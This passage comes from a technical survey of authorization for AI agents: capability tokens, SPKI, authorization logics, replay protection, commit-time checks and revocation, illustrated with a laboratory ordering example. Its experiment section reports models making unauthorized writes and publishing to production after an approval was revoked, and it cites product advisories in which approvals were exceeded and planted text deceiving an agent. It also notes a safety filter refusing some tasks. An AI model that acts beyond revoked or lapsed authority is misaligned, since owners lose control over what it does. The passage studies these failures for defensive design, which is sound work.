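| 9 | *r* | Lines 1 and 8 |

The proof for a 250-dollar order stops at line 6, because the order is in *P*₀ but not in *P*₁. If the buying agent signs a token for a helper, the helper's proof also fails, because the service does not accept handoffs from the buying agent, which is how the logic expresses T1's depth limit.

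Howell and Kotz also prove that a chain of delegations can be reduced to a single delegation. Here, the buying agent speaks for the manager on *P*₀ ∩ *P*₁. The logic therefore behaves like accumulation, in which a request must satisfy every token in the chain.

### SPKI's five-part certificates

SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, uses much the same reasoning in a practical certificate format. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, reduces every authorization certificate to five parts. For the laboratory they would be:

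| Source | Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Authorization | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own list | Self | Manager | Yes | Any order or search | No limit |
| T0 | Manager | Coordinator | Yes | Orders from A, B or C, 0 to 500; any search | 18:00 |
| T1 | Coordinator | Buying agent | No | Orders from A or B, 0 to 200 | 15:00 |

"Self" stands for the service that makes the decision. One rule combines two certificates into one:

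⟨*I*₁, *S*₁, *D*₁, *A*₁, *V*₁⟩ + ⟨*I*₂, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₂, *V*₂⟩ → ⟨*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂⟩

The rule applies only if the subject of the first certificate is the issuer of the second (*S*₁ = *I*₂), the first allows delegation (*D*₁ = true), and neither intersection is empty. Combining the first two rows gives a certificate from Self to the coordinator with T0's rights. Combining that with T1 gives ⟨Self, buying agent, no, orders from A or B of 0 to 200, until 15:00⟩. The service tests the order against this result.

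SPKI's language for rights compares two lists element by element. Any argument that a list omits is unrestricted, as in Asor's draft, so a longer list permits less. If the coordinator appended "Friday" to the list in T1, the token would permit only Friday deliveries. Under Niyikiza's closed-world rule, the same addition would make the token useless.

The delegation part is either "yes" or "no". If it is "yes", the coordinator can also pass on the right to delegate, to any depth, because SPKI has no way to allow exactly one more step.

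SPKI also absorbed an older design called SDSI, which lets each key define its own names. The manager could issue a certificate to "the university's safety officer", and the university would issue a separate certificate stating which key belongs to that officer. When someone new takes the job, the university issues a new name certificate, and the manager doesn't need to reissue anything.

### What the formal semantics clarified

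Ellison's document explains SPKI mainly through the procedure for combining certificates. Howell and Kotz gave the certificates a meaning independent of that procedure. They then showed that the procedure is sound, because each reduction of two authorization certificates applies the theorem about collapsing chains. They also found consequences that are hard to see from the procedure alone.

Howell and Kotz model the delegation bit by splitting each principal in two. One half says only what the principal's key has signed, and the other also says whatever its delegates say. The issuer of a certificate trusts the second half of the subject if the bit is set, and only the first half if it isn't. Without the bit, the buying agent can act only by signing each order itself. Howell and Kotz still consider the bit futile, for much the same reasons that Karp gives against depth limits.

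Halpern and van der Meyden point out in *A logical reconstruction of SPKI* that the SPKI document doesn't specify what happens when an issuer signs two certificates that differ only in the delegation bit. They read a missing bit as silence about delegation, so the certificate that allows delegation prevails. If the coordinator issued T1 with the bit set and then reissued it without the bit, the buying agent could keep presenting the first version.

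Negation is the most serious hazard. In this logic, a principal says every logical consequence of what it says, and everything follows from a contradiction. Howell and Kotz show that a delegation covering a statement *s* also covers "not *s*". A delegate that says both makes the delegator say every statement, so a grant over one harmless fact becomes a grant over everything. SPKI avoids this only because it has no way to write a negated statement. A constraint such as "any supplier except C" is safe because it only excludes some orders from a set. The problem arises when a token format lets agents assert denials, such as "product 417 is not hazardous" alongside "product 417 is hazardous". Howell and Kotz suggest a weaker version of "speaks for" for designers who need more freedom.

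### Letting the requester supply the proof

Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. Abadi and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every question in their calculus of principals. Even the fairly general form of the problem that arises in access control takes exponential time, because it combines joint signatures ("*A* and *B* both say *s*") with quotation ("*A* says that *B* says *s*"). They obtain a simple, practical algorithm by restricting the formulas that may appear in access-control lists and requests.

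*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) keeps the general logic but has the requester find the proof and send it with the request, so the server only checks it. For the glove order, the buying agent would send all nine lines. The ordering service would confirm that line 1 is one of its own rules, verify the signatures behind lines 2 to 4, and check that each remaining line follows from earlier ones. People now usually call the method *proof-carrying authorization*. Because the logic is general, one checker can handle SPKI, X.509 and other frameworks, each described as a set of definitions and lemmas.

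This arrangement suits agents well because a language model could write the proof without having to be trusted, since a faulty proof leads only to a refusal. The server relies on a small checker instead of a large search program. However, an agent that holds a right can still be refused because it did not find the proof. The specification must therefore count the proof as part of the request, or two enforcement points may disagree about the same order. It should also limit the size of a proof, or an attacker could tie up the checker with a very long one.

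SPKI works similarly, with the presenter supplying the certificates in the order the server should combine them. Other designs, such as Datalog systems, restrict the language enough that the server can find proofs itself. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against Datalog policies, and reports that the system raised compliance from 48 to 93 per cent.

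### Audit trails, several issuers and several organisations

An accepted proof is also an audit record. If somebody later disputes the glove order, the nine lines show which keys signed what, and line 1 shows which assumption the service made itself. An investigator with only a log entry of "permitted" would have to reconstruct all of this.

Rules with several issuers are also easy to state in the logic. SPKI has *threshold subjects*, which require, for example, two of three named people to agree. The logic can express this by stating that any of three pairs together speaks for the laboratory: the manager and the safety officer, the manager and the finance officer, or the safety officer and the finance officer. In the state-based definition, where each token has one parent, the same rule would need a new kind of token.

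The statements can come from organisations that share no database. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, describes a working system in which any host can store part of the policy and hide it from clients that have no right to see it.

Quotation lets an agent that works for two clients show which one it is acting for. If the coordinator says "the first manager says: order gloves", the service applies only the first manager's rights, even if the second manager has granted the coordinator more. This avoids a confused deputy. But Howell and Kotz found that if an agent passes on limited rights, its delegate cannot use them while quoting somebody unless the grant explicitly covers the quoted statements. Tokens must therefore include those quotations if a specification combines quotation with restricted delegation.

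### Statements that cannot be taken back

Most authorization logics are *monotone*, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. If the manager revokes T0 at noon by signing "T0 is revoked", each of the proof's nine lines still follows from the ones before it. A new order at 12:30 with the same kind of proof would therefore succeed.

One way to handle revocation is a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Halpern and van der Meyden warn that such logics are harder to understand and to compute with. These logics also work poorly when the requester supplies the proof, because a buying agent that knows of a revocation gains by leaving it out of the proof.

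In SPKI, a revocable certificate counts only if the presenter also supplies a current, signed revocation list that does not mention it, so an agent gains nothing by withholding the list. Halpern and van der Meyden show that the system stays monotone in the certificates, because an extra list can only confirm more of them, although rights still lapse as time passes. Their argument depends on SPKI's rule that two lists from the same issuer never cover the same moment. If two lists overlapped, an agent could present whichever one omitted its certificate.

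Spent rights cause a different problem, because an ordinary proof can use the same premise any number of times. The coordinator can use the premise "500 dollars remain under T0" to prove that its 400-dollar order is permitted, and an hour later the buying agent can use it to prove the same for a 150-dollar order, even though the two orders total 550 dollars. One remedy is linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it.

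A proof also justifies only one request at a time. In Tallam's example, one agent reads a dataset, a second reads another, and a third combines the results. Each read may have a valid proof even though the combination reveals something the user has no right to know.

### Adding agents to an existing permission graph

Many organisations already record permissions as a graph of relationships. For example, the manager may use the purchasing account because the manager belongs to a group that has the relation "buyer" to that account. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to such a graph without rewriting its rules for people. Their overlay has three new types: agents, *sessions* (running instances of an agent) and *scopes* (projects or departments in which a session is active). For a permission *p*, the new rule is

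new *p* = old *p* ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by people who have old *p*)

People keep exactly the permissions they had, because the part after the union sign contains only agents. The main theorem concerns the agents. Whenever an agent has permission *p* on an object, three witnesses exist:

1. a human who has *p* on that object under the original rules
2. a chain of delegations, all currently valid, from that human to the agent
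3. an active session of the agent in a scope that covers the object

The old rules mention no agents, so an agent with the permission must belong to both sets in the intersection. Belonging to the first set proves that the session exists, and belonging to the second proves that the chain exists. An induction then traces the chain back to a human with the permission. Every check uses the current graph, so if somebody deletes a delegation and no other set of witnesses remains, the agent will fail the next check. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, 1.3 times as long as without the overlay. The average check took 2.2 times as long as without it.

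The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the delegation chain is not tied to the permission. Suppose the manager delegates to the coordinator, which delegates to the price-checking agent so that it can search the catalogue. If the purchasing account is in the same scope, the price-checking agent also has all three witnesses for placing an order. In Ibrahim and Li's example, one agent receives a "document-view delegation", but the delegation relation in their formal schema does not include the permission. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a condition to each delegation or define a separate relation for each permission. Without either change, delegation within a scope works much like plain "speaks for".

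The witnesses can also come from different jobs. Suppose the coordinator works for two managers in one department, and only the first may order on a shared account. The first manager's permission and delegation supply two witnesses, and a session that the coordinator opened for the second manager supplies the third, so the coordinator's order on the second manager's behalf is approved. This is a confused deputy problem. It arises because the check passes if any human can justify the request, regardless of which human the agent is acting for. Naming that human in the request would prevent this if the session also records the name.

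### Showing that the two definitions agree

A specification may define decisions by state and explain them by proofs, but then it owes its readers a theorem that the two match. Let facts(*s*, *r*) be the statements available when request *r* arrives in state *s*: the service's own rules, the tokens presented with the request, the handoffs that the service accepts, the time, fresh evidence that no token in the chain has been revoked, and the signed request itself. The theorem to prove is

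decide(*s*, *r*) = permit ⇔ facts(*s*, *r*) ⊢ *r*

for every reachable state *s*, where ⊢ means "prove". Only the presented tokens count. A service that searched its whole store for any token that might help would bring back ambient authority.

The left-to-right direction follows by induction on the length of the chain. Each additional token adds one signature, one handoff and one use of "speaks for", as T1 does in lines 3, 6 and 7. For the right-to-left direction, we show that if the facts prove that an agent speaks for the manager on a set of requests, then the state contains a live chain from the manager to that agent that permits all of those requests.

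Halpern and van der Meyden model SPKI by recording which certificates exist at each moment and taking the smallest assignment of rights that satisfies them all. It must be the smallest because an assignment in which everyone may do everything also satisfies the certificates. They prove that SPKI's reduction rules are sound, and that the rules are complete for questions about one key, one action and one moment. Broader conclusions need additional rules. For example, a certificate valid at times 1 and 2 and another valid at times 3 and 4 together cover the whole period from 1 to 4, but SPKI's rules cannot derive this because they never lengthen a period. An enforcement point checks only whether one key may perform one action at one moment, so it doesn't need the additional rules.

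Attempting the proof for the laboratory exposes two disagreements between the logic and the state-based definition. If the coordinator signs a token for suppliers A and D, the logic permits an order from A because it takes the intersection of the parent and child permissions, while a checker that compares each token with its parent rejects the whole chain. The specification must either accept a handoff only when the child token is narrower than its parent or use intersections in the state-based definition too. The second disagreement is over the 150-dollar order that follows the 400-dollar one. To refuse it, the facts must include the balance that the service reads from its log for that one decision, and the rule for accepting an order must compare the order amount with that balance.

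The state-based definition is the better primary one for the laboratory as it stands, with one ordering service and a budget, because the manager's main concern is a total that changes with every order. The logical definition becomes more attractive once the safety office, the university and the suppliers all issue their own statements, particularly for rights that are not used up, such as searching. A combined design could use a proof to establish that the chain authorizes the order, then use the invoke move to check the balance and update the log.

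## Checking a request at the moment it takes effect

The function decide protects the laboratory only if the ordering service consults it before every order. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named this requirement *complete mediation*: the system must check authority on every access to every object. For capability tokens, it can be written as an invariant:

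for every protected effect *e* applied in state *s*: decide(*s*, request(*e*)) = permit

A *protected effect* is any change that the tokens are meant to control, such as a charge to the purchasing account.

### Every route to the purchasing account

Complete mediation also covers recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers can easily forget. Suppose the ordering service crashes at 13:00 with two orders in its queue, the manager revokes T0 at 13:05, and the service resumes the queue at 13:10. If the recovery code submits the orders without a new check because they passed one before the crash, it charges the account for both orders even though T0 has been revoked. A web form for staff or a script that retries failed orders can also bypass the check. The specification should list every route to the account and either require a check on it or exclude it from the guarantee.

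Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about storing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the system must update the stored result whenever authority changes. The ordering service can safely store the results that the signatures on T0 and T1 are valid and that T1 is narrower than T0, because the signed texts never change. For each request, it must check again whether T1 is live and whether 350 dollars remain. In an earlier version of the UCAN specification, Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues recommend accepting a proof immediately if the validator has reviewed it before and it has not been revoked. This is sound only if the validator still checks the proof's time limits and receives revocations promptly.

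### The checks in order

The table lists the checks for one order. All but the last two come from the verification algorithm in Niyikiza's draft.

| Check | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The chain is within the size limits and contains no token twice | Chains built to exhaust the service's memory |
| The manager's key signed the first token, which has not expired | Root tokens from anybody else |
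| Each later token obeys the rules that link it to its parent | Tokens that are wider than their parent, outlive it or name a different one |
| The last token permits this tool with these arguments | An order for 250 dollars under T1 |
| The holder's key signed this request, and the request names the last token | Requests from a thief who has a copy of T1 but not the key |
| The request names this service as its audience | Requests that the agent signed for another service |
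| The signed tool and arguments match the ones the tool will receive | Orders that somebody altered on the way |
| The signature is recent | Old recordings of valid requests |
| The service has not seen the request's identifier before | A second copy of a recent request |
| No token in the chain is on the revocation record, and the cost fits the balance | Orders under withdrawn tokens or beyond 500 dollars |

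The service has to verify the chain before the holder's signature, because it finds the holder's public key in the last token, and a valid signature under a key from an unverified chain does not prove that the signer is authorized. Niyikiza also requires the service to verify each token's signature before interpreting its contents, so that hostile input does not reach the more complicated parts of the program.

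### What the holder signs

Niyikiza calls the message that the holder signs for each invocation a *proof of possession*. For an order of gloves at 12:30, it would contain:

```
identifier   a fresh random value
time         12:30:00
token        T1
tool         place_order
audience     the ordering service
arguments    supplier: A, amount: 100, product: gloves
```

The agent signs the full list of arguments because T1 permits many different orders. If it signed only the token's name and the time, anyone able to alter the message in transit could change the order to 200 dollars' worth of solvent from supplier B, which T1 also permits. Interception is a realistic threat because, as Niyikiza points out, tokens pass through a model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can read them.

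The audience field is optional in the draft. If suppliers A and B each ran an enforcement point that accepted T1, a request without an audience could work at both. Niyikiza recommends requiring the field wherever more than one service might accept the same chain. A specification for agents that buy things should make it compulsory.

### Why thirty seconds is too long for a payment

A signature stays valid when someone copies a signed request and sends it again. Niyikiza recommends that the service accept a request only if its signed time is within 30 seconds of the service's own clock, before or after. This allows for small differences between clocks, but a copied request can remain usable for up to about 60 seconds.

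For a catalogue search, that is acceptable. A second search changes nothing, and the catalogue isn't secret. (A repeated read of a confidential file is less harmless, because whoever sends the copy may receive the contents.)

Replay is not acceptable for the glove order. The laboratory had spent 150 dollars by noon, so the 100-dollar order at 12:30 leaves 250 dollars of its 500-dollar budget. If an attacker copies the request and sends it twice more within 30 seconds, both copies pass every check on the chain, the key, the audience and the time. The laboratory has then bought three boxes of gloves and has 50 dollars left, and only the budget prevents a fourth purchase. A shorter window would help little, because a program can send hundreds of copies in a second.

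Niyikiza therefore requires the service to remember identifiers for any invocation with side effects, but leaves the design of that memory open. A specification has to settle at least three details:

- The service must keep an identifier for as long as the request could still pass the time check. A request dated 30 seconds ahead of the service's clock passes for the next 60 seconds.
- All servers that accept the same request must share one memory. Otherwise the attacker sends the second copy to a different server.
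- Looking up an identifier and recording it must be a single indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together will both find the identifier unused.

The newer UCAN invocation format takes a similar approach, with a random value in each request and a recommended timeout of a few minutes. It leaves the random value empty for commands that are safe to repeat. These checks don't detect a duplicate order when an honest agent receives no answer and signs the order again with a new identifier. That problem should be handled with budgets.

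### Approvals that lapse before the agent acts

An agent often reads an approval, prepares the action and carries it out later, when the approval may no longer hold. Surapani and colleagues call this *authorization decay*. Expiry times only partly prevent it, because a token can remain valid after its task is finished, and a call that was fine as the first step of a job may be wrong as the fiftieth. If people are asked to approve every step again, they tire of it and grant broad permissions to stop the requests.

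*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a remedy called *commit-time authorization*. The service decides whether to allow a change at the moment it makes the change permanent, using the facts at that moment. This settles one of the laboratory's original questions. If the buying agent sends an order at 14:59 and the service is ready to commit it at 15:01, the order fails because T1 expired at 15:00.

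Suppose that the laboratory also requires the safety office to approve chemicals, and the buying agent wants to order 180 dollars' worth of cleaning fluid from supplier B. The evidence for one exact effect is a *justification*, which has five parts:

| Part | Condition at the moment of commitment | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission names the exact effect | The safety office approved this order and has not withdrawn its approval |
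| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The catalogue entry for the fluid is the version that the office read |
| Dependencies | Any work that had to come first is complete | The price comparison has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the effect that the grant covers | Supplier, product and amount are the same |
| Eligibility | This route to the effect is still open | The coordinator has not cancelled this part of the job |

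Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and can require the other three where relevant. A standing permission such as T1 can serve as the grant if its issuer derives a separate statement from it for each exact order.

Let *σ* be the state at the moment of commitment, *c* the exact effect, and *J* a justification with grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, binding *b* and eligibility *e*. In slightly simplified notation, the validity predicate is

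valid(*σ*, *c*, *J*) ⇔ shape(*J*) ∧ trusted(*J*) ∧ coherent(*J*) ∧ live(*g*, *c*) ∧ current(*P*) ∧ ready(*O*) ∧ bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ eligible(*e*)

The first condition, shape, means that *J* contains each required part exactly once. The second, trusted, means that each part carries a signature from an issuer whom the policy accepts for that part. The third, coherent, means that every part names *J* itself. The remaining five correspond to the rows of the table. The service applies the effect only if

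there is a presented *J* such that valid(*σ*, *c*, *J*)

One complete justification is enough, even if others have lapsed. If the safety officer and a deputy both approve the fluid and the officer then withdraws their approval, the deputy's approval still justifies the order.

### Two approvals that add up to none

Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which only the coherence condition prevents an unauthorized change. An agent is trying to update a ticket in a tracking system. Somebody gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then advances to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

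| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when given | 7 | 8 |
| Grant at commitment | Live | Revoked |
| Premise at commitment, with the ticket at version 8 | Out of date | Current |
| Complete justification | No | No |

A checker that tests each part separately first looks for a live grant and finds approval 3. It then looks for a premise that matches the current version and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both statements are authentic and current, so the checker permits the update, although no live approval covers the ticket at version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this *pooling* of evidence. In logical terms, the checker has swapped two quantifiers:

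- correct: there is one *J* such that every part of *J* passes
- pooled: for every part, there is some *J* whose part passes

In the laboratory, version 7 of the catalogue entry might describe a water-based fluid and version 8 a flammable one. The safety office approves both, then withdraws its approval of version 8. Its approval of version 7 remains in force, although everybody assumes it has lapsed. A pooling checker would allow the order for the flammable fluid. Requiring every part to name its own justification prevents this, because the grant names approval 3 and the premise names approval 4.

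### Closing the gap between the check and the write

The check and the write must form one indivisible step, because otherwise somebody can revoke an approval between them. A service that controls all the relevant data can do this with a lock or a database transaction.

But the ordering service cannot lock the safety office's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*. The safety office checks its approval and issues a signed, single-use, short-lived permission for this exact order. The ordering service uses it up in the same transaction that places the order. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the order happens at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the office issued the reservation. However, withdrawing the approval during that period does not cancel the reservation.

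Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation method with simpler ones in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. Checking only the ticket's version let every revoked approval through, because revoking an approval does not change the ticket. Rereading both services shortly before the write caught approvals already revoked, but missed every one revoked between that reading and the write. The reservation method refused the revoked approvals in both cases and allowed all the legitimate changes.

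### Evidence from products and agents

Failures of this sort have occurred in released software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve, the product did something that the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, OpenClaw left out some of a command's arguments when it displayed the command for approval. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, as when OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common these failures are.

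The main experiment tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models each worked on 18 tasks, with a prompt that allowed them to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact. There were three setups, in which the agent received no signal, a factual notice, or access to a tool for checking the current status. With two such changes per task, each model had 36 runs in each setup. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task by making an unauthorized change on a service that did not check authorization.

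| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the tasks. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, since the agent could not have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but the models still went ahead in 8 to 13 (6 of 11 for Fable). A notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the runs with a notice happened because it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status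 tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while most of the other models seldom did.

A notice is therefore worth sending, but the service cannot rely on it, because a revocation can always come after the last thing the agent read. A benchmark score will not show the failure either. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, four of the models made changes after a late revocation in all 12 runs, and the official scorer gave every run full marks.

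In the coding experiment, agents using OpenHands, a toolkit for software agents, were asked to fix two historical bugs in a Python library, test the fix and publish it. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only the state of the code repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published code that passed its tests to production without permission in all 12 runs. With commit-time checks, none of their revoked publications went through. In 11 of the 12 runs with these checks, the agents then followed their instructions and published to a staging area for which they had separate permission, so refusing an action need not end the job if the agent has a permitted alternative. In the other run, the agent stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publication step, so their runs provide little evidence about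 the checks.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component that pauses for human approval. It shows the approver the situation at the time the model requests an action, then executes the action once approved without checking again. The model has no turn between the request and the execution, so even a careful model could not intervene. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 pending writes without authority. In matching runs, an added check at commit time refused all 28. Another failure required no outside change. All five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, and LangChain still applied the second.

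### Cost, and how much to put in the premises

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. The whole path, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and the two programs differed by less than one millisecond on average. These differences measure the delay from CommitGate's general-purpose logic. A service with no approval check would save more time than that, because it would also skip the reservation.

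Overly broad premises can cause many requests to be refused because of irrelevant changes. When sixteen workers tried to change the same item at once, one succeeded and fifteen failed, because the first write changed the version on which the others depended. The safety office's approval should depend only on the catalogue entry for the fluid. If it depended on the version of the whole purchasing account, every order would invalidate all the other pending orders. In the LangChain tests, approvals depended on the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had never read caused several refusals.

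### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to verify that, in a mathematical model of the system, every accepted justification has a live grant that somebody gave at the current version. The proof needs several assumptions, and each could fail in the laboratory:

- **Honest issuers and unique identifiers.** If the safety office attached a version-8 premise to approval 3, or used one identifier for both approvals, the service would accept the flammable fluid.
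- **Declared facts.** If the policy does not list the catalogue entry as a premise, the service will not notice that it changed.
- **No bypass.** The staff web form must go through the same check.
- **An indivisible check and write.** Acting on a slightly older check lets revoked approvals through again.

The proof covers the model, not the Python programs in the experiments. The main experiment shows what agents attempt without protection. Its finding of no unauthorized changes on the protected services is limited evidence for the design, because the same rule both blocked the changes and labelled them. The race tests are better evidence. Pooling appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody yet knows whether it happens in deployed products.

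A competing paper reports that its own reimplementation of the design made invalid commits in 44.5 per cent of cases. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation uses a different policy and a different final check. If that is right, the figure is a warning to implementers, because the guarantee depends on both the policy and the final check.

### Whether two tokens can authorize one invocation

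Pooling can happen with ordinary capability tokens too. Suppose the coordinator gives the buying agent a further token, T3, for orders of up to 300 dollars from supplier C. The agent now requests an order of 300 dollars from supplier A. T1 permits the supplier and T3 permits the amount, but neither permits the order. The result depends on how the specification combines tokens:

| Rule | Orders permitted with T1 and T3 |
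|---|---|
| One token must permit the whole order | A or B up to 200 dollars; C up to 300 dollars |
| Both tokens must permit the whole order | None |
| Each argument may rely on a different token | A, B or C up to 300 dollars |

The specification must exclude the last rule because it amplifies the agent's rights. It should also forbid adding the limits of separate tokens together, or an agent with two 200-dollar tokens could place a 400-dollar order.

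The current formats exclude both by accepting only one line of authority. Niyikiza checks each invocation against a single chain from root to last token, and the signed request names that last token. UCAN's invocation format also requires the proofs to form one direct line, and the arguments must satisfy the policies in every delegation along it. (Such policies could express T1's 200-dollar limit, which Prakash's description of UCAN's flat labels leaves out.)

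Some actions should need two tokens. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *separation of privilege* and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. If different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorize the action. This is useful for agents because if planted text deceives the buying agent, the order still needs the safety office's token. It differs from pooling because the requirement for a second token is set in advance and each token must cover the whole order.

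Niyikiza leaves such approvals to a separate document, which would have to define how a token states the requirement, what part of the request an approval signs, how fresh it must be and whose keys count. It must also prevent a holder from dropping the requirement when deriving a child token. For the laboratory, a suitable rule would be:

permit an invocation *r* ⇔ one presented token *t* has a live chain that permits all of *r*, and for every approval that the chain or the service requires, there is one complete and current justification that names both *t* and *r*

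The budget check then applies as before.

The earlier UCAN specification, by Zelenka and colleagues, allowed a more permissive way of combining proofs, called *rights amplification*. A token could draw on several proofs to grant something that none of them granted alone. In their example, a can of soup and a can opener may come from different people, and only somebody with both can get at the soup. This can be useful, but this kind of rule can make the safety question undecidable.

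## Revoking a right and what was derived from it

In the table of moves, revoking T0 adds an entry to the revocation record and ends T1 and T2. Designers have also used "revoke" for several other rules. The table assumes that the ordering service reads the new entry at once, which it may not. A specification therefore has to define what a revocation removes and how long the holder can keep using the removed right.

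### Three choices behind one word

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocation schemes by propagation, dominance and resilience. Each has two options, which gives eight schemes.

*Propagation* determines whether a revocation also removes rights that the recipient has passed on. A *local* revocation affects only the named recipient, while a *global* one also takes the right from everybody who got it through that recipient. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, argue for a local option with the case of an employee who is promoted. If the company revokes the old rights globally, every grant that the employee made disappears too, and somebody has to reissue them all. If the employee abused those rights, however, the grants are suspect as well. The laboratory might keep a helper's token when it replaces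 the buying agent with a newer version, but not when planted text has taken over the buying agent.

*Dominance* matters when the recipient has the same right from another grantor. A *weak* revocation leaves that other grant in place, while a *strong* one also removes it if the other grantor's own right depends on the revoker. With a strong revocation, the manager could therefore cancel the coordinator's grant to the buying agent, but the coordinator could not cancel the manager's.

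*Resilience* is whether a revocation holds against later grants. If revoking a right only deletes the grant, anyone who holds the right can grant it again. A *negative authorization* is an entry that forbids the access and overrides later grants until someone lifts it. In Bertino and colleagues' version, the entry blocks existing grants without deleting them. The manager could suspend the buying agent while someone investigates a strange order, then lift the suspension without reissuing any tokens.

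Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, found several faults in the 2001 definitions, two of which matter for agents. One is that the result of a revocation can depend on the order of events. Suppose the manager has given the same right to the coordinator and the buying agent. The coordinator is about to grant it to the buying agent as well, and the manager is about to delete the coordinator's right strongly and globally. If the deletion comes first, the buying agent keeps the manager's grant. If the coordinator's grant comes first, the buying agent loses its access, so the additional grant has left it worse off. Messages between machines can arrive in either order, so two enforcement points could disagree about whether the buying agent has access.

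The other fault is that a strong deletion stays in effect after whoever made it is no longer trusted. If a deceived coordinator deletes other agents' rights and the manager then removes the coordinator, the deleted rights are not restored. Cramer and Casini replace strong deletions with negative entries, which stop applying when their author loses the right to make them. The laboratory's revocation record should therefore include which tokens are revoked and who revoked each one.

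*Revocation in the privilege calculus* applies the classification to signed certificates of authority and concludes that resilience does not apply in its framework. The laboratory's record has a similar limit because it lists tokens, so revoking T1 does not stop the coordinator from signing an identical token for the same agent. The ordering service would need a separate list of forbidden keys to bar the agent itself.

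### A right with two sources

Suppose the manager gives the buying agent a token of its own, T4, with the same rights as T1, and that both tokens allow one further derivation. The buying agent then passes the right to a helper. Drawn as a graph of who granted the right to whom, the laboratory looks like this:

```
manager ---> coordinator ---> buying agent ---> helper
manager --------------------> buying agent
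```

The table shows three events under three rules. *Cascading* revocation deletes every grant whose giver no longer has the right. *Persistent-edge* revocation deletes only the named grant, and any other grant has no effect while its giver lacks the right.

| Event | Local | Cascading | Persistent-edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator revokes its grant to the buying agent | Both agents keep the right | Both keep it | Both keep it |
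| The manager also revokes its grant to the buying agent | The buying agent loses it; the helper keeps it | Both lose it | Both lose it |
| The manager grants it to the buying agent again | Both have it | Only the buying agent has it | Both have it |

The cascading and persistent-edge columns show the same current permissions after the second event but differ after the third. Under the persistent-edge rule, the helper regains its right even though nobody has reconsidered that right since the morning. This is convenient if the revocation was accidental but dangerous if it was deliberate.

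Token chains behave differently from all three columns, because the helper's token has only one parent. If the buying agent derived it from T1, the helper loses the right at the first event, even though the buying agent still has T4. If the buying agent derived it from T4, the helper loses the right at the second event. Giving the buying agent a new token doesn't restore the helper's right in either case. Local revocation is hard to achieve with chains, since the helper's chain contains the revoked token. Whoever revokes T1 would have to sign a replacement for the helper, but may not know that the helper exists if its token was derived offline.

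### "As if it had never occurred"

The two-source problem arose in System R, an IBM research database in which users could grant one another access to tables and allow the recipients to grant it further. Griffiths and Wade (1976) designed its authorization rules in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. They define revoking a grant as putting the system in the state it would have reached if that grant had never occurred and everything else had happened as before.

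Under this definition, the order of grants affects who keeps a right after a revocation. Suppose the coordinator grants the right to the buying agent at 10:00, the buying agent grants it to the helper at 10:20, the manager grants it to the buying agent at 10:30, and the coordinator revokes its grant at 10:40. Without the 10:00 grant, the buying agent would not have held the right at 10:20, so the helper loses it. The buying agent keeps the right through the manager's grant. If the manager had made that grant at 10:10, the helper would have kept the right too.

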